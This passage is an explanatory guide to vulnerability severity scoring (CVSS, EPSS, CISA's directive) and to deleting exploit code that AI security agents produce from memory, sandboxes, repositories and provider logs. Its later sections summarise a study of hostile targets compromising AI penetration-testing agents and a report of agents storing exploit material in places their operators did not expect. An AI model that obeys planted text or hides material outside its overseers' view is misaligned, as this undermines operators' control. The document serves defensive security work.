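OpenAI also found that some patches its engineers had merged were not running everywhere. After a merge, a server keeps running the old code until someone deploys the new version. After a small trial, OpenAI expanded its checks on deployed fixes and began commenting on each issue whose fix it had confirmed. It left automatic reopening off while it worked out how to allow for deployment delays. If engineers merged a patch on Monday and the last servers received it on Friday, a check on Wednesday would find the flaw and reopen an issue that needed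 no more work.

Chrome has the same gap on a larger scale, because Google cannot restart its users' browsers at will. Google says triage, repair, testing and release take one to two days, and that waiting for people to restart can add significantly to the risk.

One controlled copy of the exploit therefore has to be kept after the fix is merged, until the final server passes testing. Whoever tests the deployed fix needs the PoC or another input that triggers the flaw. This doesn't justify keeping any other copies.

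### Discarding the environment and keeping the lesson

OpenAI creates a new test environment for each run, then discards it and its state. Otherwise, a changed setting or half-finished patch left by an earlier run could cause the next agent to miss a real flaw or reproduce one that exists only in that environment.

OpenAI says it uses disposable environments to stop one run from contaminating the next. Discarding an environment also deletes any exploit files inside it, but agents preserve reproduction evidence for every confirmed vulnerability. The later version of OpenAI's account describes a findings database outside these environments. An exploit can remain there after its original environment is gone, so it has to be deleted separately.

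OpenAI wants each run to build on earlier ones. Much of what the agents learn goes into SECURITY.md, a text file kept with the source code. In the Defense Factory, this file holds shared context about the system, which agents at all five stages read and add to. In open-source projects, a file of that name usually tells outsiders how to report a vulnerability. Reusable skills record lessons about method, such as how to set up a service for testing.

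OpenAI warns that attackers' agents can now retain what they learn across sessions and use it to connect one weakness to another. A SECURITY.md file full of past investigations would give an intruder the same kind of knowledge without the need to investigate. Anyone who can read the repository can read the file, and deleted text stays in the version history.

OpenAI's instructions for writing SECURITY.md are narrower than its description of the loop. skills.sh's *define-security-policy* (2026), a copy of the relevant skill, limits the file to policy: where the system's boundaries lie, who might attack it, which security properties must always hold, and which problems count as findings. The triage skill adds supported versions and the protections the code relies on. None of this requires an exploit. In its notes on the scanner, OpenAI also tells users to keep scan results outside the repository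 and restrict access to them, because they can contain reproduction steps. Copying those steps into SECURITY.md would go against that advice.

Suppose Ruth's company runs its own photo service. The file should say that anyone can upload an image and that the service must reject a damaged one without crashing. An agent can use this to judge new findings, and an attacker learns almost nothing from it. A note on which damaged images get past the current checks should stay with the finding, where only the people working on the repair can see it.

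Other entries are harder to place. An agent that reads "This service relies on the gateway to check passwords" knows not to report a missing password check, but an intruder who reads it learns that anyone who gets past the gateway has free access to the service. The agents probably need that entry, so the company should restrict who can read the file or, better, add a second check to the service. A history of the decoder's past flaws is less useful for judging new findings and seems better kept in a database with its own access controls.

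Cloudflare relies on such a database much more heavily. Every stage of its discovery system saves its results there, and its engineers treat the model as having no memory of its own. They keep each agent to a narrow job that fills less than a quarter of its context window. The exploits still exist, but an agent can work without loading the history of every earlier investigation.

A shared file can also carry mistakes forward. If an agent wrongly records in SECURITY.md that an input is trustworthy, later agents may dismiss real flaws that depend on that input. Discarding the test environment does not remove the error, because it remains in the file that every new run reads.

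OpenAI's public tools contain some protection. The triage skill treats the policy as data, so nothing in it can authorise an agent to run a command, use a credential or test a new target. The verdict on a particular claim must still rest on evidence from the code. When a user marks a finding as a false positive, the scanner saves the reason and later dismisses a matching finding only if that reason still applies. Chrome's developers also write SECURITY.md files, and Google gives the files to a critic agent with a separate context window.

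These measures work less well when the policy itself is wrong, because the triage skill uses it as the main definition of what the code should protect against. OpenAI says that people review consequential changes. A policy edit under which every later agent would trust a certain input should count as consequential, even though it changes no code.

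## Severity scores: how CVSS works and why assessors disagree

OpenAI's agents rated findings against the company's own rubric. Many companies instead use a shared rubric, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams, owns and maintains it. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about a vulnerability, and a published method turns the answers into a score. Two analysts who give the same answers get the same score if they use the same version. Versions 3.1 and 4.0 are both in use, and they can give different scores for the same flaw.

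### The version 3.1 formula

The CVSS version 3.1 specification from FIRST defines a base score calculated from eight metrics. Four describe how hard the attack is: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, and whether another person must do something, such as open a file. Three describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability (what the attacker can read, change or take offline). The last, scope, records whether the damage crosses a security boundary to reach other components.

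Suppose a flaw lets anyone on the internet take full control of a server program, with no account and no help from a user. Each answer has a constant:

| Metric | Answer | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | High | 0.56 each |
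| Scope | Unchanged | None (it selects the equations) |

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.87

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The sum is about 9.76, and the method always rounds up to the next tenth, so the flaw scores 9.8. Scores of 9.0 or higher are critical. High starts at 7.0, medium at 4.0 and low at 0.1.

Now suppose a second analyst rates the attack complexity as high because the attacker must prepare for conditions beyond their control before the exploit will work. The constant drops from 0.77 to 0.44, which lowers exploitability to about 2.22. The sum is now 8.09, which rounds up to 8.1, so the flaw is rated high instead of critical.

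The Quillpix flaw leaves even more room for disagreement, because Quillpix is a library and its users run it in different ways. The same formula gives these scores:

| What the analyst assumes | Score |
|---|---|
| A photo service opens uploaded images automatically, and the attacker gains full control | 9.8 |
| The same service, but the attacker can only crash it | 7.5 |
| A person must open the image on their own computer, and the attacker gains full control | 7.8 |
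| The photo service runs Quillpix in a restricted process, so the damage of each kind is low | 7.3 |

FIRST tells analysts to assume the reasonable worst case across different deployments, which favours 9.8. It also tells them to count only outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve. If Ruth sends only the crashing image, a cautious maintainer could fairly settle on 7.5. Sending the weakest PoC may therefore lead the maintainer to underrate the flaw. Ruth can reduce that risk by explaining in the report why she believes the flaw allows more than a crash, and offering the stronger PoC if the maintainer doubts it.

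The last row of the table also helps quantify the problem with chains. An operating-system flaw that lets the attacker escape the restricted process, but requires a foothold on the machine, scores 7.8 by itself. Both flaws are rated high, but the chain should score at least 9.8.

Two companies can give the same flaw different scores and both be right, because CVSS has optional environmental metrics that let a company adjust the score for its own systems. If the vulnerable server sits on an isolated network, for example, the company can change the attack vector from network to adjacent, which would lower a score of 9.8 to 8.8.

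These scores are less precise than their decimal place implies. FIRST's scoring group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity bands, then worked with Deloitte & Touche to fit a formula to those bands. The group accepted deviations of up to half a point, so a combination of metric values that it expected to be high could score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. Assessors hardly need to dispute a few tenths of a point unless the difference moves the score across a boundary tied to a deadline.

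Assessors also calculate the base score on the assumption that the flaw exists, so the formula can correctly produce the 9.8s that Sims complains about in AI-generated reports with no real vulnerability. Version 3.1 has an optional multiplier for confidence in the report, but its lowest value is 0.92, which only reduces an unconfirmed 9.8 to 9.1, still a critical rating. Version 4.0 has no such multiplier, so triagers have to confirm that a flaw is real before its score is meaningful.

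### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) replaces the scope metric with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and damage to other systems. It also narrows attack complexity to defences the attacker must get around. A new metric, attack requirements, now covers circumstances such as a race condition, where the attack works only if events happen in the right order.

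FIRST also replaced the formula with a lookup table based on experts' rankings of groups of metric values. Under version 4.0, the server flaw from the worked example scores 9.3, and setting attack complexity to high lowers it only to 9.2. The same change lowered the score by 1.7 points under version 3.1.

In version 3.1, another optional multiplier could lower a score from 9.8 to 9.4 once an official fix existed, even if most users had not installed it. Version 4.0 removes that multiplier as well, leaving exploit maturity as the only threat metric. Exploit maturity depends on what exploit code exists and whether anyone is using it.

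FIRST asks people to label version 4.0 scores according to the metrics used. A CVSS-B score uses only the base metrics, and a CVSS-BT score also accounts for exploit maturity. Anyone who publishes a score must also publish its vector, a short string listing the value chosen for each metric.

### Whether a privately held PoC counts

Exploit maturity has three values that an analyst can choose:

- **Unreported** means that the analyst knows of no public PoC, no reported attacks and no public tools that simplify an attack.
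- **Proof-of-Concept** means that PoC code is public, but the analyst knows of no attacks or simplifying tools.
- **Attacked** means that someone has reported attacks, successful or not, or that tools such as exploit kits are available "publicly or privately".

An ordinary private PoC therefore does not count. The flaw is rated Unreported while only Ruth's company and the maintainer hold the Quillpix script, even though the script works. If either of them publishes or leaks it, the value changes to Proof-of-Concept and the score rises, although the flaw itself has not changed.

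For the server flaw in the worked example, the scores would be:

| Known exploit code or attacks | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 × 0.91, rounded up to 9.0 | 8.1 |
| Public PoC | 9.8 × 0.94, rounded up to 9.3 | 8.9 |
| Attacks, or reliable and widely available tools | 9.8 | 9.3 |

Version 3.1 is vaguer about private code. Its definition requires PoC code to be "available" without specifying to whom, so two analysts could reasonably treat Ruth's script differently.

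FIRST leaves the choice of exploit maturity to the organisations that run the software. If they do not choose, version 4.0 scores are calculated as if the value were Attacked, the worst case. A published base score already includes that assumption, so a leak does not change it. A leak raises the score only for people who had lowered it because no exploit was public.

The PHP project, which maintains a programming language used by many websites, did this for an earlier flaw. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-17544* reproduces PHP's vector, which has the same base answers as the server flaw above and sets exploit maturity to Unreported. That lowers the score to 8.1, from the 9.3 that the base metrics alone would give. Enginsight displays the 8.1 under the heading "Base Score", although FIRST's name for this kind of score is CVSS-BT. A reader could easily conclude that this flaw would do less damage than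 one scored 9.3, when the only difference is that nobody had reported a public exploit for it. The 8.1 would also be out of date as soon as someone published an exploit.

The definition of Attacked includes private tools, but the definitions of the other two values mention only public ones. On a literal reading, a security team that packages its PoC so that anyone on the team can aim it at any server has created a private tool, and the flaw counts as Attacked. An AI agent that writes a working exploit on request might also be a private tool. That reading seems too broad, because if every flaw that a company's own agents could exploit counted as Attacked, the metric would no longer help anyone decide what to patch first.

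The 8.1 is a poor guide to how carefully Ruth should store the script. It is lower than the full base score only because the exploit is secret, so it can't justify relaxing that secrecy. The base score is a better guide to storage because it reflects what the exploit would do if it got out. The 8.1 may still be a fair guide to how quickly users should patch.

### Likelihood and deadlines

CVSS mainly measures how much harm an attack could do. FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. A flaw that gives full control of a program hardly anyone uses can have a high CVSS score but a low EPSS score.

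EPSS covers vulnerabilities with published CVEs, so a remediator can't use it during an embargo. EPSS data may be missing even after publication, as in Enginsight's record for the earlier PHP flaw, which lists the EPSS percentile as unknown.

A third approach recommends an action instead of giving a score. CERT/CC developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses decision trees to do this. Nucleus Security's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* describes a version with four inputs: exploitation so far, whether an attacker could automate the attack, its technical impact, and its effect on the organisation's mission and people's well-being. The outcomes are Track, Attend and Act. Exploitation can be rated as none, public PoC or active, so a private PoC does not count here either.

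CISA made a decision rule compulsory for US civilian federal agencies in June 2026. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive, sets the deadline for fixing a vulnerability from four variables:

- whether the affected system is publicly exposed
- whether the vulnerability is in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue
- whether an adversary can automate every step of the exploit
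- whether the exploit gives partial or total control of the system.

CISA publishes the last three answers for every CVE, and each agency determines the first for its own systems. A CVSS score is not an input. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) describes this as a move away from severity, but the headline is slightly too strong because the choice between partial and total control is itself a coarse measure of severity.

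The four variables allow sixteen combinations. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* sorts them into five outcomes: a fix within three days plus a forensic investigation, a fix within three days, a fix within 14 days, a fix within 60 days, or a fix at the next scheduled major upgrade. Synack, a security testing company, says in its summary *BOD 26-04 Makes Exploitability the Priority Signal* that the investigation applies to flaws in the KEV catalogue that give total control. The three-day deadline without an investigation can apply before anyone has reported an attack, for instance when a flaw on an exposed system gives total control and an attacker can automate the exploit.

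A patch does not remove an intruder who arrived before it, so the directive requires agencies, in designated scenarios, to check whether an adversary compromised the system before they patched it. In its announcement, CISA (2026) also gives AI as a reason for the new deadlines, since attackers' use of it may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks. The rules also affect some private companies, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, is requiring matching rules by 7 December 2026.

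Publishing a PoC does not by itself shorten CISA's deadline, because none of the four variables is whether exploit code is public. But it could shorten the deadline indirectly. A script that carries out the whole attack is good evidence that an adversary can automate it, and if attackers start using the script, CISA can add the flaw to the KEV catalogue.

### The two scores for one PHP flaw

In October 2026, news of two more PHP flaws leaked before fixes were ready. Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) traces the first public claim of a 10.0 score to a post on the discussion site Hacker News. The post, since removed, cited a "reliable source". PHP's notice gave 9.2. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), an advisory from the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, repeated PHP's figure for both flaws.

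The scores may come from different versions of CVSS. EconoTimes' *PHP Issues Four Updates for Two Critical Web Server Flaws* (2026) identifies the 9.2 as a version 4.0 score, while a social media post collected in Intruder's *CVE-2026-109618* labels the 10 as version 3.1. A single post is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible because the server flaw in the worked example scores half a point lower under version 4.0 than under version 3.1.

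The CVSS version cannot explain the whole gap between the scores. Under version 3.1, a flaw can score above 9.8 only if its scope is changed, meaning that the damage crosses a security boundary. If someone calculated the 10.0, they must have decided that it did. One way to reach 9.2 under version 4.0 is to assume full damage to the vulnerable system, none to other systems, and an attack that is complex or depends on special circumstances. Whoever produced the leaked score may therefore have assumed wider damage, and PHP may have assumed a harder attack.

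The vectors would have settled this, which is a good reason for FIRST's rule that a vector accompany every score. When CERT-EU published its advisory, the 9.2 score was the only technical detail it had.

Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, lists the score first among the leak's errors but agrees with it about the severity. Both scores are critical, so administrators had the same reason to patch quickly with either.

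### Where Claude and outside reviewers disagree

Anthropic (2026) has published a much larger set of paired ratings. The company uses its Claude models to find vulnerabilities in open-source software and records them in a public ledger. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), Claude rates each finding when first analysing it. An outside security firm adds its own rating if it reviews the finding, and the project's maintainer may later supply a third, typically in a published advisory.

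On 2 November 2026 the ledger held 1,868 findings with ratings from both Claude and a firm:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |

Claude and the firms chose the same rating for 88.0% of the findings and were within one band of each other for 97.9%. These figures somewhat overstate Claude's performance, because the firms rated 65% of the findings high and a program that always answered "high" would have matched them that often. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, is about 0.78 for this table, which is still good agreement.

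Most of the disagreements involved critical ratings. The firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings, or 56%, and rated 14 of the others low. But Claude gave the same rating to 170 of the 189 flaws that the firms rated critical. Across the whole table, Claude gave the higher rating in 169 of the 225 disagreements. Its critical label therefore seems useful for deciding what to review first, but a maintainer would still need to check it.

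Anthropic attributes the gap to the severity rules that maintainers often have for their own projects, which the firms take into account but Claude does not have access to when it rates a finding. Under a rule like Apache POI's warning about exceptions, a crash that looks serious could count as a minor bug. If Anthropic is right, giving Claude each project's security policy should remove many of the disagreements. The company could test this by having Claude rate the same findings again with those policies.

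Claude's rating is already in the report before the outside review, and Anthropic does not say whether the firms can see it. If they can, some of the 88% agreement may come from reviewers accepting a rating that looked reasonable. The table also covers fewer than a third of the 6,376 findings the firms had reviewed, and Anthropic prioritises critical and high ones for reporting, so the rate could be different for a more typical set. The ratings are severity bands without CVSS vectors, so they do not show how many points apart the assessors were, or whether they disagreed about the difficulty of the attack or the damage.

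Maintainers' ratings would be a valuable check on Claude's and the firms' ratings, but Anthropic publishes no table comparing them. Many maintainers never supply a rating, and Anthropic sent 3,225 findings to maintainers directly, without the firms' independent check. Even a full table would be an unrepresentative sample, because maintainers who publish an advisory have probably accepted that the flaw matters.

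### Who decides when ratings differ

When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* bases the disclosure window on severity. For vulnerabilities reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days if the severity is critical or high and after 45 days otherwise, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner.

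Under this rule, a disagreement over severity changes the deadline only when one rating is high or critical and the other is medium or lower. In the table of Claude's and the firms' ratings, this happens for 95 findings, or about 5% of the total. Disagreements with maintainers could be more common, but the table suggests that most disputes over severity would not affect the deadline.

Deferring to maintainers makes sense because they know what their software is meant to protect against, and they have to make the repair. A maintainer who is short of time has a reason to prefer a lower rating, which can gain them 15 days. That is a small concession, because Anthropic may grant a 14-day extension anyway to a maintainer who is making progress. The larger risk is to users, who may read "medium" in the maintainer's advisory and put off installing the fix.

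Anthropic makes an exception when it has credible evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and then aims for a seven-day timeline whatever rating the maintainer has chosen. This is sensible because knowing the code does little to help a maintainer judge whether attackers are using a flaw, and a medium-severity flaw under attack can easily be more urgent than a critical one that nobody has exploited. CISA's directive also treats exploitation separately from severity, by making KEV status its own variable.

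A leaked PoC makes an attack more likely, but it is not evidence that one has happened. Anthropic gives active exploitation only as an example of a reason to shorten the deadline, so a leak could also qualify, and probably should. Daubois cites a report of early attacks on PHP the morning after the leak, so a company that waited for evidence of exploitation would have had almost no head start.

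## Removing exploit code from agent memory, test environments and repositories

Ruth's company needs one copy of the Quillpix script until it has tested the repaired library in its own product. Each extra copy adds to the risk of a leak, and the agent no longer needs the script once Ruth has reproduced the crash and sent the finding to the maintainer. She can start deleting the other copies that day instead of waiting sixty days for the release.

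### Where copies remain

The script, or a usable description of it, may be in any of these places:

| Place | What deletion does | What can survive it | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window and its summaries | Keeps the script out of the model's later input | The saved transcript and any summary of it | Whoever runs the agent software |
| Agent memory and vector databases | Stops later sessions from loading the entry | Paraphrases, source files and backups | The memory store's administrator |
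| Sandbox disks and snapshots | Removes the virtual machine and its files | Other snapshots, backups and shared folders | The platform team or cloud provider |
| Tool logs | Removes the agent's commands and their output | Copies in central monitoring systems | The log administrator |
| The model provider's logs | Ends the provider's own retention | Content the provider has flagged or must keep by law | Only the provider |
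| Version control | Removes the file from the current version, or from the history if someone rewrites it | Clones and forks | The owner of each copy |
| Tickets and chat | Removes the message or attachment | Email notifications, exports and duplicate tickets | Each system's administrator |
| Build caches | Removes saved test files and programs | Images that other machines have downloaded | The build team |
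| Training data | Keeps the text out of future training | Models that have already trained on it | Whoever trains the model |

Version control systems such as Git keep old versions of files, so if the agent saves the script to the company's code repository and Ruth deletes it the next day, anyone with access can still retrieve it from the history. Rewriting the history removes the script from the main copy, but clones (full copies on engineers' machines) and forks (copies under other accounts) have their own histories and may still contain it. An engineer with an old clone can also put the script back by accident. If the repository is private and ten engineers use it, Ruth can ask each of them to replace their clone. If it is public, she should assume that a stranger has the script, tell the maintainer, and discuss an earlier release.

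Removing an attachment from a ticket leaves copies in any email notifications that included it. OpenAI's publishing command creates new tickets each time it runs, so it could also leave the same PoC in several tickets. It is safer to put only a link in the ticket and keep the file somewhere with its own access controls.

Build systems save files to avoid repeating work, and they often package software as container images, which are made of layers. Deleting an exploit script in a later layer hides it from anyone who runs the image, but the earlier layer still contains it. The build team has to make a new image without the script and delete the old one everywhere the company stores it.

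### Why telling a model to forget removes nothing

A language model's only record of a conversation is the context window that the surrounding software gives it, so it has no private copy to edit. If a user types "forget the exploit", the software adds that sentence to the end of the session. The exploit code is still there earlier in the session, and the model processes both at the next step. It may then decline to repeat the code, but a later instruction, or text planted by an attacker, could still cause it to do so.

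Some agents have a tool for editing their own memory and may use it to delete a saved note when asked to forget something. Ruth should check the memory store to confirm the deletion rather than rely on the agent's reply. Even if the note is gone, the script stays in the current context window.

A tester can clear an exploit script from the agent's context window by ending the session and starting a new one without loading the old history. She can also edit the history if she removes the script, any output that repeats it, and any summary the software has made.

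The provider may also cache intermediate results to avoid processing the same text twice. OpenAI encrypts these caches and keeps them for at most 24 hours. Starting a new session does not clear them, but they expire automatically.

### Purging agent memory

*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), published by the US research organisation RAND, contains the most relevant advice on memory. It collects security controls for AI systems of all kinds. One control, *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*, recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory when it is no longer needed, partly to prevent the unintended reuse of "dangerous queries" and of tool outputs from earlier sessions. RAND does not mention exploit code, set a deadline or give a way to check that a purge has worked.

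An agent with memory disabled has nothing to purge, but it must start its work over each session. Encryption protects stored notes if someone steals the disk, but an agent that holds the key can still load the Quillpix note, so only purging keeps the note from both the thief and the agent.

Finding the note can be difficult. Many agents keep their memory in a vector database, where software splits text into passages and converts each into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the database returns those closest to the agent's current task. It could therefore return a note about Quillpix while the agent is testing a different image library.

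Ruth's colleagues can use the agent's own similarity search to find paraphrases as well as exact copies. They describe the flaw in several ways, delete the relevant passages they find, and repeat the searches until they find no more. This is decent evidence that none remain, although the searches could still miss an oddly worded note.

They also have to delete the file the passages came from. OpenAI's service stores files and vector stores separately and keeps each until the customer deletes it. OpenAI then takes 30 days to remove a deleted vector store from its servers.

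A company can avoid most of the searching for exploit code in agent memory by giving each assignment its own memory store and deleting the whole store when the assignment ends. Before the deletion, someone can move any general lessons into a reviewed file, as OpenAI does with SECURITY.md.

### Erasing test environments

Long-running sandboxes collect scripts, credentials and tools that an intruder could reuse. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends either creating a sandbox for a single task and then destroying it, or rebuilding it on a schedule, such as weekly for virtual machines. This advice is for coding agents in general. For exploit work, the disposable sandbox is better because a weekly rebuild could leave the Quillpix script in place for seven days.

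Deleting a virtual machine often just marks its storage as free for reuse. The US guide to erasing data properly is NIST SP 800-88, and Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, published its current revision in September 2025. The draft that Chandramouli and Hibbard released in July describes three methods:

- To clear a device is to protect its data against simple recovery through the normal interface, usually by overwriting it.
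- To purge a device is to make recovery infeasible even in an advanced laboratory, while leaving the device potentially reusable.
- To destroy a device is to make both recovery and reuse impossible, for example by melting it.

A cloud customer cannot physically destroy the provider's disks and usually cannot access them to overwrite the data. The draft suggests that cryptographic erase may be the only workable option. The customer encrypts the data from the start and later destroys the key, which leaves the data in place but unreadable. Destroying the key takes a fraction of a second, but the method fails if someone stored the data before turning encryption on or if a copy of the key survives in a backup.

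If Ruth's company encrypts each sandbox with its own key, destroying that key makes the sandbox's disk unreadable, along with any snapshots encrypted with the same key. If all the sandboxes shared one key, the company would have to either keep the exploit or lose every other project's data. Destroying a sandbox's key doesn't affect copies of the exploit that have left the encrypted disk, such as the damaged image in a shared folder.

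According to NIST's announcement, the final revision of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* refers readers to other standards, such as IEEE 2883, for most erasing techniques but keeps its own guidance on cryptographic erase. It also clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device may be acceptable, which is useful for companies that keep their cloud keys in a separate service.

Like SP 800-115's clean-up rule, the draft presumes that an organisation already knows where its sensitive information is.

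### Which rules cover exploit code

The Secure AI Lifecycle (SAIL) framework from Pillar Security, an AI security company, has an entry called *Insecure Storage of Red Teaming Artifacts*. It covers test payloads, exploit scripts and reports from red teaming, which means attacking a system with permission in order to test it. The example is a notebook of exploits left on a shared drive after testing. Pillar Security recommends keeping artefacts in an encrypted vault, giving each one an expiry date, tracking each deletion or archiving with a ticket, and automating the clean-up. The entry belongs to the framework's phase for testing AI systems, but the measures suit exploits that an AI system has written for other software just as well.

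None of this guidance directly addresses exploit code in agent memory. Pillar Security's entry mentions exploit scripts but not memory. RAND's control does cover memory, though without mentioning exploit scripts, and NIST's guide applies to storage media regardless of content. A company that purges the Quillpix note is therefore applying a general rule to a case the rule doesn't mention. An auditor using only Pillar Security's entry could easily approve a company that had emptied its shared drives but never checked its agents' memory.

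A company could purge agent memory, as RAND recommends, and record the purge under a ticket with a deadline, as Pillar Security does for files. This would add little work because the company already needs a ticket for the finding.

### Copies held by the model provider

An agent using a hosted model repeatedly sends its context window to the provider, so the provider may receive the Quillpix script dozens of times. The customer usually cannot delete the provider's monitoring logs and can only choose terms that limit them.

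OpenAI keeps its API's abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to prevent harm. Its main interface for agents also stores responses for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives 30 days as the normal limit for its API, but up to two years for content that its classifiers flag as violating its usage policy. Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives 55 days for prompts and outputs sent through the Gemini API for developers. Google Cloud, a separate platform, may keep suspicious prompts for up to 90 days.

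Some customers can get zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep prompts or responses after processing them, but companies doing security work often find this harder to get. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives approved security teams looser safeguards, requires data retention for everyone enrolled, except organisations that already have an exemption for the Claude Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days of retention for those models, even for most customers who previously had zero retention. OpenAI approves customers separately for its Daybreak security programme and for zero retention.

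Anthropic says it keeps requests because some misuse shows up only when its systems can compare many of them. That is a sound reason, since an attacker's individual requests may look much like Ruth's. But the policy means companies that handle a lot of exploit code often have to leave a copy with their provider for a month. Anthropic also warns that its classifiers still sometimes block permitted security work. If such a mistake also marks a session as a policy violation, the exploit code could stay in Anthropic's records for two years.

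OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a compromise called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across requests while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, and OpenAI's staff receive only limited warning signals. An organisation must set this up to use GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention, and it then has one more store of transcripts to include in its own clean-up.

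OpenAI has been developing an option in which it stores the content but the customer holds the encryption keys, which should let the customer make the content unreadable by destroying the keys (cryptographic erase). Google Cloud does not encrypt its abuse-monitoring logs with customers' keys, so those logs stay readable after a customer destroys a key.

Once a model has been trained on exploit code, the code can't be deleted from it the way a file can. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer agrees. Anthropic lets users on consumer plans allow training on their chats. If a user deletes a chat, Anthropic leaves it out of future training but cannot remove it from training runs in progress or models it has already trained. Ruth's company would face the same limit if it trained its own model on its agents' transcripts, so it would have to filter out exploit code before training.

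### When the target attacks the tester

In *Red Teaming the AI Red-team*, Pasquini and Bazyli studied whether the systems that an AI agent tests could attack it in return. They examined ten of the most popular AI penetration-testing systems, whose agents attack a computer system with its owner's permission. They played a malicious target and tried to compromise the person running the agent. They found shared architectural flaws, and in one demonstration they gained the ability to run their own code in the agent's environment.

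An attacker with that ability could steal passwords and the results of other tests, use the agent to attack someone else, or try to persist into later sessions. Pasquini and Bazyli regard some compromise as unavoidable because a testing agent has to handle whatever a hostile target gives it, and they concentrate on limiting the damage. Their study shows such attacks can work but does not measure how often real targets attempt them.

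The main recommendation is to separate the worker, which runs commands, from the orchestrator, which plans the work and holds the memory and credentials. Operators should reset the worker for each new test, treat everything it produces as malicious, and have a person approve what passes into memory. That person could also remove exploit details from each entry before the agent saves it. This review would be slow with hundreds of findings, but writing fewer notes would speed it up.

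If the agent's memory of each assignment is not kept separate, one hostile target could collect the exploits from every assignment the agent remembers. Resetting the worker would not help if the exploits were in a memory store that each new worker could open.

Agents can also put exploit material where their operators do not expect it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation pooled material in shared internal storage. A company should therefore search every place its agents could write to, including those they had no reason to use.

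### What an approved repository needs

The company should keep its copy of the exploit code in a repository approved for that purpose, separate from its source code repository. Suppose Daniel, who manages evidence for Ruth's security team, is the copy's custodian. He approves each request for access and deletes the file when its retention period ends, and a named deputy covers his absences. A shared mailbox is a poor substitute for a named custodian, because everyone who reads it can assume that someone else will delete the file.

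The repository's access list should name people and leave out the testing agents, because everything in a repository that an agent's account can open becomes part of that agent's working context. People who need only the image that triggers the crash should not be able to open the script that runs commands.

Daniel should encrypt each finding with a separate key. He can then delete one finding, including its backups, by destroying every copy of its key, without affecting the others. Separate keys also reduce the risk of storing all the company's exploits in one place, since a thief who gets one key can read only one finding.

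Exploit code should be deleted by default when its expiry date passes. Daniel might set that date at 30 days after the deployed fix passes its test, and require a written reason for any extension. He also needs a fixed date for reviewing the finding if no fix arrives. Otherwise, the exploit for an unfixed flaw would stay in the repository indefinitely.

An access log records who opened the file, when and why. Daniel should not be able to edit it, because it also records his access. Anthropic describes a similar log for its staff's access to customers' conversations and says reviewers cannot suppress or change its entries. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends keeping a record of custody for decommissioned hardware until it is destroyed, and the same kind of record works for a file.

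### Regression tests that are also exploits

A regression test checks that an old bug has not returned. The obvious regression test for Quillpix uses the damaged image, which is itself a PoC. The maintainer will probably want to keep the image in the public tests for as long as the project exists, and Ruth has no authority to delete it.

The maintainer can still publish only the crashing image. If the image that runs a command depends on the same fault, it adds nothing to the test, because the repaired library should reject both. A narrower test could pass a bad value directly to the repaired function, without a complete image.

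The maintainer could also keep the test private for a few weeks after the release, while users install the fix. The operating-system projects would still need the test to check their own updates, so the maintainer would have to share it with them privately. Once the test is public, an expiry date is pointless and any agent that later works on Quillpix may read the test, which is another reason to choose the weaker image.

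Ruth's company may want to run the same test in its own automated checks, but these checks copy their files to many machines. Until every service that uses Quillpix has the fix, an isolated program should fetch the image from Daniel's repository, run the test and delete its copy.

### Whether deletion destroys evidence

The main objection to deletion is that it destroys evidence. An engineer who needs to retest a fix may have no working exploit input, and a company that suspects its agent of misconduct may have no record of what the agent did. The usual solution is to keep one sealed copy and its hash, and delete the rest.

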